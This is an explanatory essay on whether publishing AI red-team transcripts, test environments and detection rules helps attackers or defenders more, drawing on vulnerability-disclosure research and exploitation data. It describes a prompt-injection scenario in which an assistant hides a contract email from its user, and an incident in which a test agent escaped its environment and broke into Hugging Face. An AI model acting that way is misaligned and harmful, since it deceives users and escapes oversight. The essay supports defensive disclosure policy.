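# Publishing AI red-team transcripts, evaluation environments and detection rules: does it help attackers or defenders more?

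## What is being published, and who can use it?

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it to find out how it fails. People who do this regularly end up with records of successful attacks, mock-up systems for running more of them, and often written rules for detecting them. They then have to decide how much of this material to publish. Other defenders and attackers would both like to have it, and anything posted on the open internet is available to both. People in software security have argued for decades over the same choice about flaws in ordinary programs, and they have kept records good enough to check some of the arguments, but almost nobody has collected such records for AI material.

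### Red teams

The term "red team" comes from American war games, in which a "blue team" fought a "red team" that played the enemy. Cybersecurity borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to get into a particular network or building. The AI version is looser, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Testers typically prompt a model repeatedly, changing their approach, until it produces something its makers meant to prevent. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the practice as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. The target may be a chatbot or an agent, which is a model that can also take actions such as reading mail, running commands and editing files. In some tests, the AI system attacks other systems so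 that testers can find out what it could break into.

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) describe how a cyber red team and its host agree in advance on what the team may touch and who handles the findings. They recommend that the host allow publication after a grace period. AI testers often have no such agreement.

CSET cautions that a red team can prove that a weakness exists, but not that none is left. Testers therefore have a collection of successful attacks against particular versions of particular systems.

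### Transcripts, environments and detection rules

One harmless scenario can illustrate all the material at issue. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models and succeeded 8,648 times. In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asks an AI assistant to check the inbox for urgent mail. One message is a fake advertisement with a planted instruction to mark the e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys, and the user gets a pleasant summary that doesn't mention the contract.

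A **red-team transcript** is the record of such a test. It contains the user's request, the planted text, the assistant's actions and its final reply. An **attack trace** is the step-by-step log of what an agent did during an attack. Traces come from real break-ins as well as tests.

A defender can use the planted text to train a filter that catches similar messages, or replay the attack on a product before selling it. An attacker can copy the text or, with more patience, work out why it succeeded and write a new version that the filter has never seen. Copying helps only if the attack works outside the test that produced it, and some attacks do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary of the same contest by the US government's AI testing centre, describes families of attacks that worked across models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten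 the sturdier models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A transcript of a successful attack on a well-defended model is therefore probably the most useful kind to copy.

Unfinished attacks may also be useful to attackers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, warns that sophisticated attackers could complete what an agent left half done, but it did not measure this. The warning fits loosely with a Cisco study of real hackers' conversations with AI tools, covered in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Experienced hackers gained a good deal, while novices struggled to get beyond making the tools for an attack. If transcripts work the same way, they mostly help people who were already dangerous. An exception would be a prompt that anyone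 can paste into a chat window.

A large trace from a real incident appeared in July 2026. An agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran AI models over a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, it had rebuilt the timeline and extracted **indicators**, which are details that help identify a specific attacker's activity, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Anyone deciding whether to publish a trace faces a similar problem, because the text of an attack is the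 same whether an investigator or an attacker is using it.

An **evaluation environment** contains what someone needs to rerun a test. For the mail scenario, it consists of the fake inbox, the mail tools, the user's request, a blank where the attack text goes, and the scoring. A small program checks whether the assistant took the harmful action. A language model then grades the reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it hides the manipulation, and the attack counts as successful only if every grade is above 7. ExploitGym is a much larger example, with 898 tasks built on real software flaws. Each task includes the flawed program's source code, an input that triggers the flaw, and a running copy of the target with a secret string that the agent can reach only by breaking in.

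A defender can use a published environment to test an assistant, change something, and test again to see whether the change helped. An attacker can use the same environment to refine attacks, trying a thousand phrasings on a private machine and getting an automatic score for each, without an AI provider seeing the failures. Developers who want a good score may also use published tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The test prompts are secret, partly because a developer can train a model on public ones and raise its score without making it more robust. Such training would leave defenders without a trustworthy test, even if no attacker ever used the prompts.

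A **detection rule** is a written pattern that raises an alert when logs, files, network traffic or prompts match it. In the mail scenario, a rule could fire when an incoming message contains instructions for an AI assistant and the assistant then marks another message as read. SigmaHQ, a public collection, has more than 3,000 rules for log files. Snort covers network traffic, YARA covers files, and a newer format, Agent Threat Rules, covers attacks on AI agents. Some Sigma rules describe behaviour that almost any intruder might show, while others describe a single campaign or piece of malware and are useful only while that threat is current.

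Security teams run detection rules on new logs and on old ones, where a match may reveal a break-in that nobody noticed at the time. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, matched the published stages of the attack to rules that its customers could switch on. One rule raises an alert when a web server starts an unexpected program, such as a command shell. Elastic was describing its own product, and its replay of the intrusion used mock data and public accounts. Elastic does not claim to cover attack tools designed to evade the rules. When a rule is public, an attacker can try to build such a tool by running it against the rule privately and changing it until the alert stops.

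### The life of a software vulnerability

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of such flaws since 1988, describes the process in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It starts when someone finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maker. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against others. The maker then plans a remedy, ideally a **patch**, which is a software change that removes the flaw.

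Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a calendar program on 1 March and tells the maker privately on 3 March. On 1 June the maker releases a patch and announces the flaw under a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. On 10 June someone posts **exploit code**, a program that demonstrates or carries out an attack using the flaw. On 20 June a security company records the first **exploitation**, a real attack on a system whose owner did not permit it. A hospital that uses the calendar program installs the patch on 15 July.

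The **time to exploit**, counted from disclosure to the first recorded exploitation, is 19 days here. The hospital was exposed for 44 days after the announcement, and attackers were already exploiting the flaw during the last 25. If the first attack had come on 20 May, the time to exploit would be minus 12 days and the flaw would be a **zero-day**, one that attackers use before its disclosure or before a patch exists. To study many flaws together, researchers also use the **exploitation rate**, the share of published vulnerabilities with recorded exploitation, and catalogues of **known exploited vulnerabilities** (KEV), which list flaws with evidence of attacks. All these measures miss attacks that nobody noticed.

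In practice, the phases can come out of order or repeat, as CERT/CC notes. A patch can reveal a flaw before anyone describes it, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the change. The hospital's ability to respond matters as much as the maker's. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can add to attackers' advantage if the people running the software can't deal with it.

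This history is the best comparison available for AI material. In both cases, attackers and defenders can read what is published, and defenders race to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The dates of the main steps in this history are also recorded, so researchers can compare attacks before and after disclosure across thousands of flaws. Hardly anyone has tried this for jailbreak prompts.

The analogy with software flaws is weakest on repair. Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on the problem of doctored images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. If a weakness can't be fixed, defenders can't get ahead of attackers by patching it quickly after publication. Sinha and colleagues add,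 though, that Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors, has no general fix either, and the industry copes by patching specific attacks and adding layers of protection.

The two also differ in scope, since a CVE entry usually concerns particular products, while the contest's most general attacks worked on models from several companies. Maple and colleagues add that publishing a benchmark means making public claims about how systems compare instead of reporting one defect, so outsiders need evidence to believe them. The comparison with software security probably holds best for detection rules, which do the same job in both fields, and for environments such as ExploitGym that contain ordinary software flaws. It holds least well for jailbreak transcripts.

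### Security and the other reasons to publish

The security value of publishing is its **net defensive benefit**, the harm it prevents minus the harm it adds. People also publish for reasons unrelated to security. Scientists need enough detail to repeat a test, customers may want to check a company's safety claims, and the public has an interest in knowing that an AI agent broke into a company. Any of these reasons can justify publication even if it stops no attacks, but they shouldn't be counted as security benefits.

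The Hugging Face disclosures served several of these purposes at once. The advice to users to replace their access tokens and Elastic's list of rules were both security measures. Bruce Schneier raised a question of accountability in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), where he asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer-crime statute. That question is just as relevant whether or not the technical details protected anyone's server. Both attackers and defenders can learn from the detailed timeline, which the programmer Simon Willison said in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) doubled as a crash course in modern attack methods.

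The other aims often need less detail than full publication provides. A reader needs to know that the intrusion happened and whose agent did it to ask Schneier's question, but doesn't need the commands. Checking a benchmark requires the raw records, but an auditor can read them in private, and Maple and colleagues keep theirs for that purpose. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from all backgrounds wanted more openness about red-teaming, especially enough for outsiders to assess how an exercise went. CSET also thought companies had understandable reasons to withhold test details, including trade secrets and security.

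### What to release, to whom and when

Publishers therefore choose what to release, to whom and when. The organisers of the hijacking contest gave different audiences different material. Anyone can download the environment, which doesn't include the contestants' attack texts, and read 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model. The organisers chose those attacks because they did not work on any closed model. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything.

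Maple and colleagues publish scoring rules, error rates and results for broad categories of attack, but withhold the exact prompts and the code. They also withhold each system's results by type of hazard, because they cannot yet give proper margins of error. Publishers can also edit a document before releasing it. An incident transcript from the UK AI Security Institute, excerpted by Willison (2026), uses placeholders for the accounts and people involved and summaries in place of the model's full reasoning, yet a reader can still follow what happened.

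Hugging Face published a short notice on 16 July, three days after the last action it recovered, when it had closed the holes that let the agent in. The full timeline followed on 27 July. It covered about 17,600 actions and came to 23 pages when a writer for Fortune (2026) printed it. Waiting has an advantage over the other choices because it leaves an organisation free to release a file later, whereas publication can't be undone. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

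Many researchers give no sign of having decided whether to release their code. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built to break into computer systems. Researchers released their code for 21 of the papers, and for another six they printed the attack prompts without the full code. Four papers said the code was unavailable or restricted for security reasons. Happe and Cito found nothing about availability in the remaining 23.

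## What decides whether published knowledge favours attackers or defenders?

People deciding whether to publish tend to compare the choice with software security. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing prose, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software. Critics made the same comparison. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

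Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought AI researchers were borrowing conclusions as well as terms from software security. In their view, disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, but only because of particular facts about software that may not hold for AI. They set out what someone would have to check in any field to tell whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more.

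### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers anyway. Researchers sometimes also argue that their own paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument, even where it is true, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every group could justify publishing by saying that another group soon will.

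Published knowledge helps attackers only if they can use it. Some papers contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and skill. Defensive knowledge, such as a public detection rule, can help attackers too.

Publication does little for the least capable attackers, who can't apply the knowledge, or for the most capable, who would have found it themselves. The attackers who gain most are those in between, who can use the knowledge but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

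The width of the band of attackers who benefit depends on what someone publishes. Ready-made exploit code extends it down to "script kiddies", who run other people's programs with little understanding. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it upwards, because even skilled attackers would rarely have reached it alone. Different parts of a single release can have different bands. Code mostly helps less skilled attackers, since skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one. Similarly, the exact text of a successful prompt injection is most useful to attackers who can only copy it, while an explanation of why it worked is most useful to those who can write a new one.

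### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know about a weakness before it is published. A warning helps them a lot when the weakness is one of many hidden in a system, but very little when there is one obvious way to misuse the technology and everyone has thought of it.

If published knowledge is new to defenders, how much it helps them depends on how many people work on a solution. AI security may have too few such people. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) classified 1,162 citations in 16 review papers and found 1.24 papers on attacks for every one on defences. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15. These ratios are only a rough sign of a shortage, because a good defence may take longer to develop than an attack, and the paper does not argue that the numbers should be equal. Defenders also have limited time. *The Ethics of Autonomous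 AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes language models taking seconds to produce plausible but wrong security reports that experts spend hours or days reviewing.

For publication to help defenders, a fix also has to exist and people have to adopt it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks door by door all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing such flaws was normal in the researcher's field, computer security, where a website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once.

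Most of these factors favour disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, many computers install it automatically, and flaws are common enough that attackers would probably find plenty without help. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes a reasonable case for disclosure once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. But they don't weight their factors, so two people can agree on how each one applies and still disagree about whether to publish.

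### How long a secret lasts

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why soldiers believe in secrecy and programmers say there is "no security through obscurity". He imagines a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves. It works well against the first intruder but badly against the tenth, because anyone who survives knows where the pit is and can tell others. The value of a secret therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and how easily they can share it.

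Attackers can test a firewall thousands of times at almost no cost, and they can take apart a popular program at home. Aitel (2004), in a mailing-list argument with Swire, said that an attacker needs only one copy of a program because they can run it as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this doesn't hold when the program runs on someone else's computer and the attacker lacks continuous access. Both points apply to AI. People can attack a downloaded model privately and without limit, whereas the company that runs a hosted model can watch the attempts and close accounts.

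According to a reply on the blog Shostack + Friends, defenders have to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and a defender who guesses too low will wrongly expect a secret to last for weeks.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders. It helps mainly defenders in the open-source case and attackers in the military one. It helps neither side much when the information is practically in the public domain, and helps both a good deal in what he called the information-sharing case. Most red-team transcripts probably belong in this last group, so showing that they help defenders doesn't show that they help defenders more than attackers.

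Swire found disclosure most useful when many outsiders need the information and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to act. His 2001 example was a flaw in Microsoft Outlook. Even if Microsoft told only authorised technicians, it would be telling thousands of people, perhaps millions, and the secret would leak. It is much easier to tell the operator of a hosted chatbot about a flaw in private than to tell everyone who has downloaded a model.

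### Who searches faster

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when governments should release information that terrorists could use. They separated general information, which helps people find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a known weakness in a particular place.

Both sides search general information for weaknesses. Releasing it speeds up both searches, and the government gains if it and the public find and fix weaknesses sufficiently faster than terrorists find them. For example, two academics used public data on fingerprint readers to study the US border system. They found that people on a watch list could get through by making their fingerprints harder to read, and that scanning more fingers would largely solve the problem. The system's managers had not thought of the trick, so they would not have known which experts to consult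 privately.

For a known weakness, Shapiro and Siegel weigh the chance that terrorists know about it against the chance that an attack would succeed. In an invented example, terrorists have an 80% chance of knowing and a 50% chance of success, so the overall risk is 40%. If publication makes them certain to know but improves the defences enough to cut their chance of success to 30%, the risk falls to 30%. If they had only a 20% chance of knowing beforehand, the same publication would raise the risk from 10% to 30%. Publication is therefore more attractive when terrorists probably already know about the weakness and the defences would improve a lot. Shapiro and Siegel add that officials should also expect little public backlash if an attack follows.

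Publication can also pressure owners who are reluctant to pay for protection. American power companies kept few spare transformers until a series of articles pointed out how long replacements would take. But strengthening one target may send attackers to another. If an AI company fixes its model after a disclosure, a competitor's model could become the easier target.

Shapiro and Siegel believed that society could usually out-think a terrorist cell. This is less obvious for AI, where attackers range from teenagers to skilled criminals and governments. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, on the more cautious side of the counterterrorism debate, argues for voluntary restraint, without formal limits on speech, when writers describe vulnerable infrastructure or imaginative attacks.

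### When an attack pays

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, put the same trade-off into a small economic model. An attacker who makes k attempts on randomly chosen computers expects to earn

ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck

where

- ρ is the value of one successful attack to the attacker
- n is the share of computers that have the flaw
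- θ is the share of those computers that someone has protected, for example by installing a patch
- C₀ is the one-off cost of writing or obtaining exploit code
- c is the cost of each attempt.

An attempt succeeds with probability n(1 − θ), so it brings in ρn(1 − θ) on average and costs c. If that difference is negative, every attempt loses money and the attacker stays at home. If it is positive, each further attempt adds the same amount, so the attacker makes as many as possible. Arora and colleagues call this limit κ. An attack therefore pays when

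κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C₀.

(The condition printed in their paper has ρ outside the inner bracket, which does not follow from their own profit formula.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one computer in five has the flaw, a success is worth $50, each attempt costs $1, the attacker can make 1,000 attempts, and exploit code costs $5,000. With nobody protected, an average attempt brings in $10, so 1,000 attempts leave $9,000 after the cost of the attempts and $4,000 after the cost of the code. The attack stops being profitable once 40% of the vulnerable computers are protected. If someone publishes code that cuts the cost of the exploit to $500, the attack stays profitable until 85% are protected.

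Arora and colleagues get the total for all attackers by multiplying the figure for one attacker by the number of attackers, N, and by the share who know about the flaw, m. They also let C₀ vary between attackers, because some are better programmers than others, so lowering it brings in more of them. Publication raises m almost immediately and may lower C₀ as exploit code spreads. It also raises θ as people protect their computers, but this usually takes longer. A patch for a secret flaw has all three effects. If attackers already know about the flaw, a patch can't raise m much, but it may still show them how to write the exploit code.

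Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publication raises m, the share of attackers who know, from 10% to 60%, and that nobody was protected before. If the attackers who know behave as before, the number of successful attacks is proportional to m(1 − θ), where θ is the share protected. This product goes from 0.1 to 0.6(1 − θ), so successful attacks fall only if θ after publication is more than five sixths, or about 83%. The table varies the share of attackers who knew before publication and the share protected afterwards, keeping awareness after publication at 60%. Its middle columns give successful attacks as a multiple of the number before publication.

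| Attackers who knew before | 50% protected afterwards | 80% protected | 90% protected | Protection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 6 | 3 | 97% |
| 10% | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 17% |

The outcome depends heavily on how many attackers already knew, which is the number publishers are least likely to have. It also depends on how many more attackers find out. If awareness rises from 10% to only 20%, protecting half the computers is enough to break even. Existing protection raises the total share that must be protected to break even. If half the computers were already safe and awareness goes from 10% to 60%, that share is about 92%.

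These figures each describe a single moment, but protection takes time. Suppose awareness jumps to 60% on the first day, while protection climbs steadily from zero to 90% over 30 days and stays there. During that month, attackers succeed 3.3 times as often as they would have if awareness had stayed at 10%. Afterwards they succeed 40% less often, but it takes roughly another 170 days for that reduction to offset the first month's extra successes. It would take less time if the secret would have leaked anyway, and more if publication also made exploit code cheaper.

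Arora and colleagues expected attacks to spike and then decline, but they didn't think theory could settle the matter, so they counted attacks on decoy computers.

### Does openness help less in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. Their main reason is that attacks that use AI often exploit ordinary human habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This relied on people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which can't be patched like a software flaw.

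They also doubted that detection would make up for this. The makers of Grover, a fake-news generator built for defensive research, found that articles which had already passed through their detector were harder for it to catch, unless they retrained it on many of the new ones. A detector for fake voices might require someone to monitor private calls, and might raise false alarms about real people. Finally, the defenders were often large companies such as Facebook, whose researchers were among the people most likely to make the discovery themselves. These companies would learn less from publication than attackers with fewer experts and computers.

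This argument rests on examples of AI used as a weapon against people, but much red-team material concerns attacks on an AI system, which has an owner who can change it. A strong reply, drawn partly from Shevlane and Dafoe's own framework, is that a hosted model resembles a website. Its provider can change the model or its filters once and protect every user, without waiting for users such as hospitals to install anything. Attackers may also know the technique already, since the thousands of successful attacks in the hijacking contest suggest that discovery isn't especially hard. If they do, the lower rows of the table apply, and a modest improvement in protection would justify publication.

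The reply is convincing for a narrow mistake, such as letting an assistant send email without asking. It is less convincing for a general weakness, because central control helps a provider distribute a fix but not find one. A filter that blocks the published wording may protect users only from people who copy it. Other companies' models may also have the weakness, and each company has to fix its own.

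It fails almost entirely for weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one, and an attacker who wants to exploit the weakness will keep the old version. Honest users can switch, though some won't hear about the problem. For these models, θ may rise slowly and level off well below the value needed in the table.

### Do AI agents widen the middle band?

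People in the middle band can apply knowledge but not discover it, and AI agents can now do much of the applying. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an agent using GPT-4, now a very old model, exploited 87% of a set of disclosed but unpatched flaws in an early experiment. GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) presented a system that starts from the written description of a flaw, builds a copy of the vulnerable software and writes an attack. The system succeeded on some flaws that had no public exploit code.

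*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the best three of 20 agents on 80 flaws. They coped with simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several components and a login. Limits like these go out of date quickly. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents worked from patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They triggered more than half of 100 flaws, or 64% with repeated runs, though triggering a flaw is still a step short of a usable attack. They also triggered more than half of the flaws reported after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain the result.

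All this moves the lower edge of the band down. Someone who once needed exploit code may now need only a patch or a paragraph of description, so withholding the code delays attackers less than it used to. In the Arora model, C₀ falls even when the publisher omits the dangerous part. An attacker still needs a capable model that doesn't refuse the work.

The upper edge of the band may move down as well. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) recounts that the agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown vulnerabilities. If an attacker's agent can find a flaw on its own, publishing that flaw adds little. The band widens only if agents improve faster at using published flaws than at finding new ones. That seems likely for attackers with weaker models, since a patch shows the agent where to look, but probably not for attackers with the best models.

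Defenders can use AI agents too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a system in a US government contest that found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, though people still have to install the patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, a problem attackers don't face. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that attackers will probably gain more if AI makes undiscovered flaws plentiful, but that more capable AI could reverse this by writing provably secure software.

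## How many published flaws are attacked, and how soon?

Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, keeps a catalogue of them several times the size of the one kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the company found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities between January and June. That is 1.4% of the number of CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) published in the same six months. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

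The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. CVE numbers have kept growing since. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%.

A steady share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws, and other counts also show an increase. In July, The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) found no rise in CISA's catalogue, but by 27 November CISA had added 324 flaws, against 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's analysts counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, more than the 127 in all of 2025. The analysts attribute the growth to attackers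 quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

### Which flaws belong in the ratio

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, deliberately does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones. The CVE programme has let more organisations issue CVE numbers, which raises the published total even if software and attackers stay the same. GitHub and VulnCheck have also been adding entries for old flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Some of the fall in the exploited share from 2.7% to 1.4% is therefore probably due to changes in how flaws are recorded.

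The two numbers also cover different flaws. VulnCheck's 495 include 148 that had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation. A cleaner measure follows only the flaws published in a single year. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. This share will grow as attackers exploit more of the 2025 flaws in later years.

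*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) covers a longer period and reports a similar result. Of about 418,000 CVE records in a database at Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, 3,690 (0.9%) had evidence of exploitation. CISA's narrower catalogue gives roughly 0.3% for 2026 so far. The rate depends on the catalogue, but in all of these counts more than 98% of published flaws have no recorded attack.

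### The first day and the first month

VulnCheck measures speed by comparing the day a CVE appears with the earliest evidence of exploitation. The table groups its entries by that interval.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
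| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The table only weakly supports VulnCheck's conclusion that attackers are getting faster. The median fell from 120 days to 80, mainly because fewer entries were more than a year old and more were between one month and one year old. The share of exploited flaws with evidence of exploitation in the first month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

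The drop in exploitation by publication day, from about 29% in 2025 to 23.43%, is also weak evidence of a trend. The figure for 2024 was 23.6%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), so 2025 may have been an unusual year. VulnCheck also counted flaws by publication date and found that attackers had exploited about 200 of those from the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

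The 23.43% is the share of exploited flaws that were attacked by publication day, which is far higher than the share of all published flaws. If the 495 exploited flaws are 1.4% of the CVEs published, there were about 35,000 CVEs. The 116 flaws exploited by publication day are then about 0.3% of them, or one in 300, and the 200 exploited within a month are about 0.6%. Both percentages are approximate because the 1.4% is rounded and a few of the 116 may have been published before January.

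The 116 flaws are not all zero-days either. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck report, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers exploit some flaws after a public advisory but before anyone publishes a CVE. Judged by the CVE date, these flaws look as if they were attacked before any public warning.

### Minus seven days

Google's best-known figure sounds much more alarming. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025. Google counts from the release of a patch rather than from disclosure, so a negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was released. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

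Kutscher takes this to mean that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from a mean. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although nine of the ten flaws had a patch before they were exploited. An earlier Google study, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, provides better evidence. In that study, 97 of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 were zero-days. The mean time to exploit was still plus five days, so the mean is a poor guide to how common zero-days are.

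The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business server software. Their disclosure is still relevant, because at least two groups exploited the Microsoft SharePoint flaw before the patch and three more did so afterwards.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted only flaws of high or critical severity. The number that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The median time between publication and a listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026.

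| Source | Flaws covered | Interval measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | All those newly recorded as exploited, first half of 2026 | CVE publication to earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days |
| Kutscher | Exploited flaws known to Google, 2025 | Patch to exploitation | Mean of −7 days |
| Rapid7 | High and critical flaws in CISA's catalogue, 2025 | Publication to CISA listing | Median of 5 days |

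These results are consistent with each other and with the low exploitation rate. Speed is measured only for flaws that attackers exploit, while the exploitation rate covers all published flaws. Suppose that 1,000 flaws are published one year and attackers exploit 20 of them after 30 days. The next year, 2,000 are published and attackers exploit 28 after five days. Attackers have become six times faster, but the exploitation rate has fallen from 2% to 1.4%.

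All three companies sell help with the problem they measure. Rapid7's press release follows its numbers with the need for "preemptive security operations", which the company offers. Mandiant investigates break-ins for a fee. VulnCheck sells a list of the flaws that matter, so it benefits when customers believe that those flaws are few but urgent. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but they do affect which number goes in the headline, and the raw counts deserve more trust than words like "collapse".

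### What the dates record

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy have no such product to sell, although they helped build the free software they used. They wanted to know how long attackers exploit flaws before a patch exists, so they collected 3,758 exploited flaws, a few without CVE numbers, from open catalogues, vendors' notices and reports of sightings. Most of their paper is about why the question is hard to answer.

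They found a dated patch for only 590 of the flaws, or 15.7%. The others may also have been patched, since for 821 of them a public record points to a patch but doesn't give its date.

The exploitation dates are even less reliable. Of the 3,756 dates, 2,401 are just the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 are first-hand detections, nearly all by honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Catalogues also list flaws in bulk, often years after attackers started using them. CISA's catalogue began with 287 flaws on a single day in November 2021.

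Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded the bulk listings and the cases where they couldn't tell which date came first. Of the remaining flaws, 307 had patch evidence before exploitation evidence, and 59 had it afterwards, by a median of 7.6 days. Even this modest result mostly measures the time from a catalogue listing to a fix from a distributor such as Red Hat, which may arrive well after the original programmers' fix.

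In their first attempt, 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) were actually the dates when someone had published exploit code. A program that collected entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of such code, had labelled each one as an attack. After the correction, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86, and the median wait for a patch after exploitation fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. They found the mistake, which the averages could not have revealed, because their system keeps the source of every date.

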